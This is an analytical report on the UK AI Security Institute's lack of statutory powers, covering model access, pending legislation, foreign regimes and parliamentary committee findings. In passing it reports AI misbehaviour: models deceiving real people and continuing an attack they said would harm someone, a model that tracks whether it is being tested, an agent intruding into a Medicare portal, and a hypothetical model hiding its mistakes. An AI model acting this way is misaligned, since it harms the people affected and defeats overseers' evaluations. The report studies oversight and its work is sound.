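None of the reports supports a link between the July incident and the decision to withhold Mythos 5.1, although AISI's highest-risk cyber tests were still on hold when the model came out. ITPro mentions the incident in its article on Mythos 5.1 but does not give it as a reason. Relations between AISI and the model's developer had not broken down, since they went on to share and discuss their findings about the incident. OpenAI, whose model had also misbehaved in the July test, let AISI examine GPT-6 Astra while the same tests were on hold.

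### How access resumed

By 23 October, about a month after Politico reported the White House's request, AISI had tested both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 for its investigation of the July incident. Its researchers ran the models with the hacking filters off and could read their full written reasoning, much deeper access than ordinary customers get. The date and terms on which Anthropic provided the models are not public.

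The results for Mythos 5.1 give some idea of how useful an earlier test might have been. The model almost never attacked an outsider in the wider set of scenarios, but in the replay of the July incident it often continued the attack in circumstances where it answered, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. The size of this mismatch between its answers and its actions depended on how the question was worded. The mismatch was slight at most when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

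Anthropic's partners had been using the model for more than seven weeks when AISI published this, and they might have supervised it more closely if they had known. Even with full access, AISI might not have found the problem before 1 September, because it designed the replay in response to the July incident, which it was still investigating in the autumn. But access would have given AISI a chance to look, and Anthropic could have acted on any findings before any partner had the model.

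AISI did test the next model in the series, Mythos 5.2, before its release, and found that the model nearly always considered whether it was in an alignment test. So the September lapse did not end AISI's early access to Anthropic's most capable models. But AISI had no legal right to that access before or after the lapse, and the companies or the White House could interrupt it again.

### What the column could have taken into account

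The column appeared in the second half of September, after the meeting at Dumfries House on the 17th. The table shows which parts of the two cases were public by then.

| Event | Date | Public before the column? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI reports the July incident | 4 August | Yes |
| Press reports that AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 | By 9 September | Yes |
| Politico reports the White House's request | 24 September | Only if the column appeared in the last days of the month |
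| AISI announces new safeguards and resumes most tests | 1 October | No |
| AISI and Anthropic publish their investigations | 23 October | No |
| AISI publishes results for a pre-release Mythos 5.2 | December | No |

The author could have used the July incident to support the column's argument. AISI had seen one of the world's most capable models deceive real people without anyone telling it to, and had published the details within a week. That is close to what the executives wanted an outside tester to do. To be fair, the author would also have had to mention that AISI had given the model the means to reach those people and had taken about three days to notice.

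An executive who preferred private evaluators to a government institute would have faced much the same risk of an accident. ITPro reported that misconfigurations at Irregular, the private company that also assessed GPT-6 Astra, had led to incidents involving models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The July incident also cannot show how often tests go wrong, because it arose from a single evaluation, part of which AISI had set up incorrectly. The 40,000 older records would be a much better guide, since they cover many kinds of test and include tests in which nothing unusual happened.

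The Mythos 5.1 report was the more serious omission, because the author took AISI's access for granted. The author could not have known that access would resume, but the report was at least a week old and several outlets had repeated it. The author could have made the argument more accurate by acknowledging that AISI tests only what the companies give it, and could still have argued that AISI was the best tester available.

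It is even harder to estimate how often access lapses. The two known cases came within a month of each other and may have had the same cause, so they should not count as two independent failures. AISI had studied more than 30 systems by the end of 2025, and the press described Mythos 5.1 as the first major model it had missed, which suggests that refusals were rare. However, AISI does not publish a list of the models it requests but does not get, and the public learned that it had missed Mythos 5.1 only because somebody spoke to a newspaper.

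## What the law lets the institute do

When the column appeared in September 2026, AISI could not act as a regulator because no Act of Parliament gave it any powers. It could not make a company hand over a model, delay a release or pay a fine. In October ministers proposed a law that would let the government inspect AI companies and make them test their models. In early December Parliament was still considering the proposal, and it was unclear what part AISI would play in using the proposed powers.

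### AISI's legal position

Without a special law, a British government department can hire scientists, sign agreements with companies, award grants and publish research, much as a private organisation can. But it needs Parliament's authority to force anyone to do something or to punish them for refusing. AISI is part of a department and has no statutory footing, meaning no Act sets out its existence, duties and powers. Anthropic therefore broke no rule when it released Mythos 5.1 without an AISI test.

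Ministers can also change AISI without asking Parliament. They renamed it in 2025 by announcement, and the break-up of DSIT is a larger change. Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, reported in July that an urgent question in the Lords had put the new government under pressure to clarify its AI funding and strategy. An Act would give AISI some protection, because ministers would have to go back to Parliament to alter its duties or abolish it.

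### The law that Labour promised

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July repeated the aim more cautiously and did not list a bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within a year. His law would have made the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turned the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day.

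Such a law would have made the column's claim much stronger, because AISI would have had a right to test models and some independence from ministers. The government postponed the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers wanted to align with the new Trump administration, which was hostile to AI regulation. Britain still had no law on frontier models when the column appeared.

Other British regulators have powers over some uses of AI. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can act against websites that spread illegal images, including AI-generated ones. These powers cover particular harms to the public, and none lets a regulator examine a frontier model before release to see whether it could help someone build a weapon.

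### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

MPs and peers who wanted powers over AI had no AI bill to amend, so they turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It updates regulations from 2018 that require providers of essential services, such as energy and health care, to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that the government introduced the bill in November 2025 and that it passed from the Commons to the Lords in June 2026.

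Under the Bill, an organisation would have to notify its regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours of learning of an incident, and send them a fuller report within 72 hours. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the duty would also cover incidents that compromised a system's security without interrupting any service. This matters for AI because an intruding software agent might do nothing visible for weeks.

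Several proposals to add powers over AI were public before the column appeared:

- In June the MP Alex Sobel proposed emergency powers over data centres and AI models. Sobel (2026), in *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, defined an emergency partly as a compromise of important computer systems to which an AI system in a data centre had contributed.
- In August ministers proposed a power to stop companies in critical sectors from using a particular technology supplier.
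- For the Lords committee stage, which began on 1 September, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, put forward a clause on AISI itself. A list of amendments published by UK Parliament gives its title as "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers".
- By 4 September ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security, as Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported.

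Three days later, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that peers had also called for an emergency power to shut down dangerous systems.

Lord Clement-Jones's clause is the most relevant to the column. He would have had no reason to propose inspection and enforcement powers for AISI if it already had them. The clause had little chance of becoming law at that stage because the Bill was in Grand Committee, where a single objection defeats an amendment. Peers mostly use amendments there to make ministers explain their position. Still, the column's author could have found out that Parliament was discussing whether to make AISI much more like a regulator.

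### The minister's speech of 12 October

Narayan set out the government's plans at Imperial College London about three weeks after the column. He began with the factory laws of the early nineteenth century, which were meant to protect children in the mills but achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, with only four inspectors for thousands of mills. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) draws the lesson that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws.

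This is a good argument for AISI, which has far more experts than the mills had inspectors. But the Act of 1833 let the inspectors enter a mill and punish an owner who broke the law, and AISI lacks such powers. Britain in 2026 had the opposite problem from the one Narayan described, because it had recruited inspectors but had not yet passed a law for them to enforce.

Narayan told AI companies to listen when their own scientists warned of danger and to investigate unexpected behaviour. "If you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," he added. A minister who could stop a release would not have to rely on such an appeal. Narayan also promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but did not say in that passage what the legislation would be.

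The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, was more specific. The government would "explore" using the Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI systems, including those that evade human oversight. It would also look at how organisations could identify and report serious incidents and near misses. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would work on how to respond to incidents caused by software agents, which might spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

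Most of this would make Britain harder to attack but would do little to control the companies that make the models. The government also planned to use frontier AI to find weaknesses in its own systems, after two pilots helped to identify and fix more than a thousand. AISI's new work was mainly technical. It would help to shape international standards, and Narayan said it would publish that afternoon its first view of where they were most needed. Standards can become the basis of regulation, since an inspector needs something to measure a company against, but companies can ignore them until a law or contract requires them.

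### The clause of 19 October

A week after the speech, ministers tabled a new clause for the Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the clause is meant to help the government understand how cyber security incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation would follow, after consultation with industry. Ministers make these detailed rules under an Act, and Parliament can approve or reject them but can hardly ever amend them.

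Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, interprets it much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article for the website UnHerd. Smith argues that the clause would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. The government would have very broad discretion to inspect the companies, test their platforms and require developers to test their models, Smith writes, and politicians could then impose sanctions on those that did not comply.

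A developer would fall under the Bill through its customers. Smith writes that if an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, the model and its developer could both be covered as a critical supplier. The Bill uses this term for a business that an essential service depends on so heavily that a failure there could cause serious disruption. The term includes developers of open-weight models, who may not know who is using their models.

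The two accounts are compatible, because the official one gives the purpose of the clause and Smith describes how far the powers could reach. A power meant for investigating incidents could still cover every leading developer, since some of Britain's energy companies or data centres probably use their models. But a developer whose model only drafts letters for an energy company is not critical in the ordinary sense of the word, while one whose model controls part of the electricity grid is. The reach of the powers will therefore depend heavily on how strictly the regulations define a critical supplier.

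If a software agent at an energy company got into systems it was not supposed to touch, the company would report the incident within 24 hours. On Smith's reading, the government could then inspect the developer, test the model and order further tests. That would be a large improvement on AISI's position, because the developer could no longer decline. But the model would already be in use. Amodei and Hassabis wanted a body that could keep a dangerous model off the market, and a power to investigate incidents would normally apply too late for that.

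Smith describes the new powers as belonging to the government, which does not necessarily mean AISI would hold them. Existing cyber rules divide enforcement among several regulators. The Information Commissioner, for example, is responsible for digital service providers. Few of these regulators could test a frontier model themselves, and AISI would be the obvious body to do it for them, either under the regulations or as an adviser. As an adviser, AISI would still have no powers of its own, but the regulator it was helping could make the developer cooperate.

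As introduced, the Bill allowed fines of up to £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for the most serious breaches. If the same limit applied to AI developers, a company with a turnover of £20 billion could be fined up to £800 million.

Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks said that a duty to report AI incidents would have little effect unless companies also monitored their agents (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). She pointed out that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian Medicare portal took months to detect and disclose. A 24-hour deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident does not help if the company fails to notice it.

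Smith's complaint about scrutiny is also partly justified. Ministers tabled the clause at the last stage when peers could make substantial changes, and she expected 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. Leaving the details to secondary legislation gives Parliament less say over them. The government's best defence is that a separate AI bill could easily take another year.

The Bill was close to becoming law by early December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter reported that the Lords would consider the Commons' response on 7 December. Both Houses must agree on the whole text before the Bill can become an Act. The new powers over AI would probably take longer to have any effect, because ministers would still have to consult the industry and write the regulations.

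### The directors' letter and the G20

On 30 November AISI published a letter to Burnham from its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. Civil servants rarely publish their letters to a prime minister, so this one suggests the institute had unusual standing in the government. But only ministers and Parliament can enlarge AISI's powers.

At about the same time, Burnham was seeking wider agreement through the global pact on human control of AI that Hassabis endorsed. Narayan had said in October that AI would be a central focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes the United States and China, where the leading developers are, so it is a sensible place to seek common guardrails.

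The G20 works by consensus and cannot pass laws. Even an ambitious pact would leave each government to decide how to enforce it, and AISI would still need an Act of Parliament to compel a developer to do anything. The United States, which had already opposed such mechanisms in the G20, could block an agreement. AISI could be useful in the negotiations because governments are more likely to accept limits on dangerous systems if somebody can check whether a system complies.

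### Who can compel developers elsewhere

The European Union has the most complete set of powers. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses one. The European Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require the developer to restrict the model or take it off the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, the month before the column appeared.

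The United States has fewer rules written for the purpose, but its government has shown that it can stop a release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which officials could see the most capable models up to 30 days early, and it expressly did not require a licence. But that month the Commerce Department also imposed a compulsory export-control order on Anthropic. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis on the legal website Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice.

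Three American states have passed their own laws. California and New York mainly require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring annual independent audits. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such state requirement.

| Jurisdiction | Who holds the power | What it can compel | Position in early December 2026 |
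|---|---|---|---|
| UK, existing position | Nobody, for frontier models as such | Nothing; AISI tests by agreement | Unchanged since September |
| UK, October clause | The government | Inspections and tests, with sanctions for refusal | Before Parliament |
| European Union | The European Commission | Documents, access for evaluation, and restriction or withdrawal of a model | In force since August 2026 |
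| US federal government | The Commerce Department | Withdrawal of a model through export controls | Used in June 2026 |
| California | The state government | Published safety plans, and incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | The state government | Published safety plans, and incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | The state government | Annual independent audits | Law takes effect in 2027, audits in 2028 |

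In September 2026, the European Commission had most of the compulsory powers in the executives' summer plans, though developers do not need its approval before releasing a model. AISI had been testing models for longer but could not compel anyone to cooperate. If the executives only wanted a public body that could examine their models and restrict the dangerous ones, the Commission was the closest existing match.

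### Enforcing a British law on an American company

Parliament can pass a law that applies to a company in California, but enforcing it there is much harder. British inspectors have no right to enter an American office. American courts generally do not enforce foreign governments' fines, so Britain would have to collect from the company's British assets.

A much smaller case shows the difficulty of enforcing British law against a foreign company. In October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for failing to answer its requests for information. 4chan's lawyer said it would not pay, and the board had already sued Ofcom in an American federal court. A large AI company would behave more cautiously, because it has British customers and a reputation to protect. OpenAI and Anthropic also have offices in London, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, so a British court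 could act against their local operations.

The US government is a greater obstacle, as its September request to hold new models back from AISI showed. In October, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models again. Muncaster reported that these included Google's Gemini 4 Argon and that the Trump administration had earlier blocked access for testers outside the United States. The Cabinet Office said the tests followed work with the developers and the US government, so Britain recovered its access by negotiating.

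A British legal right to test the models might not have changed the outcome. A company would have had to choose between a British fine and a dispute with Washington, which could freeze its models. Most companies would probably obey Washington. A legal right could still help when a developer has no instructions from its own government and would prefer not to wait for a test.

Britain's most practical leverage is over its own organisations. The supplier power that ministers proposed in August would let them order companies in sectors such as energy, water, transport and health to stop buying from a supplier, restrict the use of its products, or disable and remove installed equipment. Ministers adapted it from the powers they had used against Huawei equipment in 5G networks (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). An order would bind the British customer,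 so it would work even if the supplier had no office or property in Britain. Ministers would not have to name the supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order.

Such an order would also hurt the customer, which might lose a tool it relied on. Smith argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models because it has no general-purpose developer of its own, and that these models are essential for fixing software weaknesses before attackers exploit them. A threat to exclude one company is fairly credible because its customers could switch to a competitor, but it would not be credible to threaten all the American companies, especially for a government that uses their models to protect its own systems.

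Smith also cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union, compared with the United States. She attributes the British delays to regulatory friction. But Britain had no law on frontier models, so any friction must have come from other rules, such as those on data protection or online safety. The comparison with the European Union still gives some reason to think that tougher rules could reduce Britain's access to models, though the difference is only four percentage points.

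Restricting sales in Britain would also not prevent an attack from abroad. Narayan acknowledged in his speech that Britain cannot protect itself alone because some models are openly distributed.

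## What parliamentary committees and outside experts concluded

Two parliamentary committees reported on AI regulation in the autumn of 2026. Both pointed out that developers deal with AISI voluntarily, and both wanted new powers to keep dangerous systems off the market. Writers and politicians who share the column's view mostly praise AISI's expertise, as the second committee did. There is more disagreement about whether AISI or a separate regulator should hold the new powers.

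### Support for the voluntary arrangement

Olson, whose May column most resembled the one in Mint, admitted that it might sound outrageous to prefer Britain over the United States as AI's overseer. Her title presents Claude Mythos as a showcase for London's skills, and AISI had published its test of Mythos Preview about three weeks earlier. The Economist has similarly described Britain as the nearest thing to an AI safety inspector.

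The Mythos test is good evidence of AISI's skill, but the word "inspector" suggests powers that the institute lacks. Olson also wrote before the press reported that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1, so she had less reason than the column's author to doubt AISI's access.

Some politicians defend the voluntary arrangement too. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, Lord Harper, a Conservative, opposed a single AI regulator and preferred a short law directing existing regulators to apply common principles (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He named AISI as something Britain was doing well, citing Matt Clifford, an adviser to two prime ministers, who had called the institute's work world-leading.

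Clifford later took a job with Anthropic, one of the companies AISI tests. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) is a letter of 4 September from the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, to Narayan. She objected that Clifford had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Her complaint was about ARIA, and AISI may deserve Clifford's praise. But many of the people who know AISI best have worked for AI companies or invested in them, so their approval is weaker evidence than an outsider's.

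The best evidence for the voluntary arrangement came from Baroness Lloyd, the minister who answered the June debate. She said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both strengthened their models' safeguards because of AISI's findings, and that the institute's close collaboration with developers was extremely unusual internationally. If she is right, two leading companies have changed their products without legal pressure, but that does not show that they would have been less helpful to a body with legal powers.

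Doubts about voluntary access go back to at least 2024, when Computer Weekly reported that an earlier Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was concerned by a Politico story. According to Politico, AISI had been unable to test some models before release, although developers had agreed to such tests at the Bletchley Park summit. This seems to conflict with the Financial Times's description of Mythos 5.1 as the first major model that a developer had kept from AISI before launch. Both accounts could be right if the earlier cases involved less important models or ended with AISI getting access. Otherwise, voluntary access had a worse record than the 2026 coverage suggested.

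### The human rights committee

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six members from each House of Parliament, published its report on 14 September, three days before the meeting at Dumfries House, so the columnist could have read it. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's summary on Parliament's website, notes that developers engage with AISI voluntarily and that AISI has no statutory power. It adds that British regulators cannot test AI systems before release, or prevent a release if the risks are unacceptable.

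The Joint Committee on Human Rights had studied the subject for over a year. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), says the committee received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings, with witnesses from technology companies, regulators, universities and campaign groups. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, had already proposed emergency powers over AI in June. But the conclusions were not his alone, since ten members were present when the committee agreed the text, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026).

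The committee wanted an AI Act and a single independent regulator. The regulator would write codes of practice, monitor harms and punish companies that broke the rules, and it could withdraw systems from the market. Systems that posed a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them. Low-risk uses, such as planning a party, would face lighter rules.

Much of this has little to do with frontier models. The committee's examples included sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for disciplinary action. A fairly simple program can cause serious harm of this kind, and AISI would have no reason to test it for hacking skill. The report is strong evidence that AISI lacks legal powers, but part of the committee's case for a new regulator rests on problems that neither the executives nor the column addressed.

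One recommendation concerns the most powerful systems and goes further than anything the executives proposed. The committee wanted to prohibit very powerful AI, such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, where it risked causing widespread and very serious harm, including by evading effective human control. Hassabis expects artificial general intelligence within a few years, so his company might soon be building something the law would forbid. A developer would presumably reply that its system was controllable. That claim would have to be tested, and AISI's work on evaluation awareness suggests that a capable model could behave well throughout the test.

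Computer Weekly reported that at a hearing in February, existing regulators had told the committee they would prefer a body to coordinate their work rather than a single regulator, because AI is a general-purpose technology. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, compared AI with medicines, which can do both enormous good and great damage. "We would not dream of not having a specific medicines regulator," she said.

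The regulators' argument is persuasive for ordinary uses of AI, since a financial regulator probably understands a lending program better than a new AI agency would. It is less persuasive for frontier models, which reach banks, hospitals and schools at about the same time. No existing regulator is responsible for examining such a model before it reaches all these institutions.

The government had two months to reply. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says that the deadline passed with no commitments and that the campaign group joined others in complaining to the Prime Minister. Narayan (2026) had told Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in a letter of 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

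### The business committee

Byrne's committee focused on frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes its hearing on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. MPs put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then questioned AISI and senior officials.

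The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) followed on 18 November. The MPs called AISI's work invaluable but wrote that "AISI is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation, they found, does not guarantee three things:

- access to a model before release;
- disclosure of incidents;
- action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

Mythos 5.1 is an example of the first problem, and the long delay in disclosing the OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal shows how the second can arise. No company is publicly known to have released a model after AISI advised against it. A regulator would matter most in that third situation, so the committee's case for a power to halt models rests mainly on hypothetical cases.

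The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements but did not sort them by whether they need legislation. Sorting them this way is a useful test of the column's argument, because AISI's funding can help only with gaps that skill and staff can fill.

| Gap identified by the committee | Could AISI fill it without a new law? |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Partly, by advising those who decide |
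| Statutory powers of access to models | No |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Yes, where the developer agrees |
| Controls on training, containment and use inside the company | No |
| Evidence of safety before release | Partly, by testing the models it receives |
| Compulsory incident reporting | No |
| Powers to restrict or halt deployment | No |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models | Partly, by testing models first if developers share them |
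| Liability and redress | No |
| Protection for whistleblowers | No |

AISI could do something about four of the ten, and in three of those it would need the developer's cooperation. Doubling its budget would not change any of the answers marked "No". The report came out two months after the column, but most of the gaps already existed in September.

The committee thought Britain might need a combination of five approaches: specific rules for known risks, a general legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal offences for misusing models, and an international convention. The general duty is the most interesting for frontier AI, because it would cover dangers that nobody had thought of when Parliament passed the law. But developers would find it hard to know in advance how much precaution was enough.

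The MPs also tried to answer the objection that regulation would hold back growth. They cited OECD estimates that AI could add up to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth, which they valued at up to £38 billion in extra output each year. They argued that businesses and the public would adopt AI widely only if they trusted it. Narayan had told the human rights committee much the same, according to a UK Parliament transcript. The argument is reasonable, but the OECD figures estimate what AI could contribute, not how much regulation would increase trust.

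The government came closest to answering on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before a parliamentary committee. Byrne (2026) published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham set out four principles: human control at every level, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. He suggested that independent experts might work inside the companies, as Amodei had proposed. He also said he had gathered from speaking to the leading developers, including Anthropic, that some of them thought government intervention was needed.

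Burnham also quoted the letter AISI's directors had sent him, in which they were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. AISI's own leaders therefore did not think existing arrangements had solved the problem.

Byrne said the four principles echoed many of his committee's own, and verification and incident reporting clearly do. But the Prime Minister did not promise a regulator or a power to halt a model when he set them out, and those were the parts of the committee's plan that AISI could least replace. Byrne also saw a difficulty with verification, saying that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about its use of AI to keep AI safe. Such redactions can stop outside experts from telling the public what they found, even when their judgement is fully independent.

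### Should the body that tests also regulate?

The business committee wanted a regulator separate from AISI. ControlAI would give the regulator's powers to AISI itself, and the clause that Lord Clement-Jones proposed in September took a similar approach. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*, reported that speakers at a parliamentary event on 7 September asked for licensing of advanced AI and a statutory footing for AISI. Those requests are compatible with either plan, because an Act could give AISI legal independence without letting it license or fine anybody.

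The main argument for a single body is that expertise is scarce. AISI already finds it hard to compete with the companies' salaries, and a new regulator would need many of the same people. A single body could also act faster, because a separate regulator would first have to understand AISI's finding and decide whether it agreed.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) makes the fullest case for keeping AISI separate from a regulator. It recommends making AISI legally independent of ministers but not giving it a regulator's role, which would threaten its position as a trusted technical body. One of its models is the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health data and is legally independent of the health department, while the Information Commissioner enforces data law. As a warning, the institute points out that the government promised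 to make its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation independent but never did, which left the centre less effective.

In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposed a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI. They thought the best option might be to keep AISI separate, as a source of expertise for the regulator, much as the National Cyber Security Centre provides expertise within government. *From Turing to Tomorrow* records the worry behind this design, that regulatory powers would make it harder for AISI to work with companies on the science of safety.

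Suppose a developer notices, two months before a launch, that its model sometimes hides its mistakes. The developer might ask AISI for help if the worst outcome is an awkward conversation. If AISI could block the launch or impose a fine, the developer's lawyers might advise it to investigate privately first, and AISI would learn of the problem later or perhaps never.

The weakness in this argument is that AISI would have to tell the regulator something. If it passed on nothing, the regulator might approve a model that government scientists knew to be faulty, but if it passed on everything, developers would risk as much by confiding in AISI as in the regulator. The Tony Blair Institute wanted AISI to share relevant information with regulators for defined purposes, including to help them hold developers to account, so its own plan gives up some of the candour it is meant to protect. As a compromise,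 the regulator could receive the results of any test it ordered, while AISI kept its voluntary research with companies confidential unless it found an immediate danger.

There is little evidence about how much candour AISI would lose. Anthropic did not share Mythos 5.1 with it before release, despite the institute's voluntary status, and the European Commission's powers are too new to provide a comparison. The companies also have an interest in the answer, since a tester that cannot punish them is more convenient. The Tony Blair Institute drew up its paper with people from industry as well as universities and civil society.

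The argument from independence is stronger. A separate regulator could provide the outside scrutiny that the Fortune article called for after the July incident. It could also overrule AISI if the institute seemed too lenient towards a company whose models it hoped to keep receiving. This gives the two-body plan a modest advantage, provided the regulator can compel access and uses AISI's testers instead of trying to recruit a rival team.

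Baroness Chakrabarti's comparison with medicines fits this arrangement fairly well. A medicines regulator usually decides whether the evidence from trials paid for by the manufacturer is good enough, rather than running trials itself. The comparison supports having a regulator for AI, but it does not show that the regulator should carry out every test.

Another plan would leave most enforcement where it is. In *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, Holmes describes his bill for a statutory AI Authority that would coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps and monitor risks across the economy. He cites a finding from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, that 89 per cent of the public support an independent regulator. The figure does not show whether people would prefer a new regulator, a coordinating authority or a stronger AISI.

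Baroness Lloyd defended the government's version of this approach in June. She said regulators understood their own sectors, and ministers had asked 19 of them in January to publish plans for enabling safe uses of AI. Money is one obstacle. According to the Tony Blair Institute, the government had allocated £10 million by September 2024 to improve existing regulators' abilities, about a sixth of what AISI now receives in a year. Coordination would not solve the problem of access either, because regulators who lack the power to examine an unreleased model don't gain it by working together.

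### Other proposals for AISI's future

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want to make AISI less dependent on early access to models. They suggest that it help build a British industry of private companies that check AI systems. AISI would develop its Inspect platform into a common standard and set requirements for testing the AI used in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service could then certify companies that met them. Because AISI would teach others to test, the proposal resembles the Tony Blair Institute's view that AISI should not carry out every evaluation itself.

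This would make better use of a small staff, and a bank could have its own AI system checked without waiting for AISI. It would help less with an unreleased frontier model, because a private tester needs the developer's permission just as AISI does. Private testers also depend on the companies that pay them. A developer choosing among several certified testers might prefer one known for finding few problems, so somebody would have to check the testers' work.

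Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to lead research into neglected subjects, such as how to identify a software agent and trace what it has done. They think it could mediate impartially between countries because it belongs to neither AI superpower. In The House, Taylor described AISI as keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China, while "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew. AISI's standing with both countries could suffer if it also had to punish their companies, which is another reason to give enforcement to a different body.

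A separate regulator would still have limited influence abroad. Ritchie and colleagues wrote that Britain lacked the direct influence of the United States over the AI industry, the market power of the European Union and the economic weight of China. Chatham House similarly argued that Britain would need the support of both superpowers at the G20. The business committee opened a further call for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention in 2027.

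### What expert opinion can settle

The two committees, Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and the Tony Blair Institute looked at AISI for different purposes, but none of them thought it had a regulator's powers.

The House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) notes continuing disagreement about what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Nobody can yet say from experience whether British developers and their American competitors would tell a regulator less than they tell AISI, because Britain has never had such a regulator. Counting the committees and think tanks on each side would not help much, since they often heard from the same companies and relied on the same few incidents.

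The business committee wanted the government to decide how much risk to accept, which is a political choice. Scientists would advise ministers, and Parliament would hold ministers to account.
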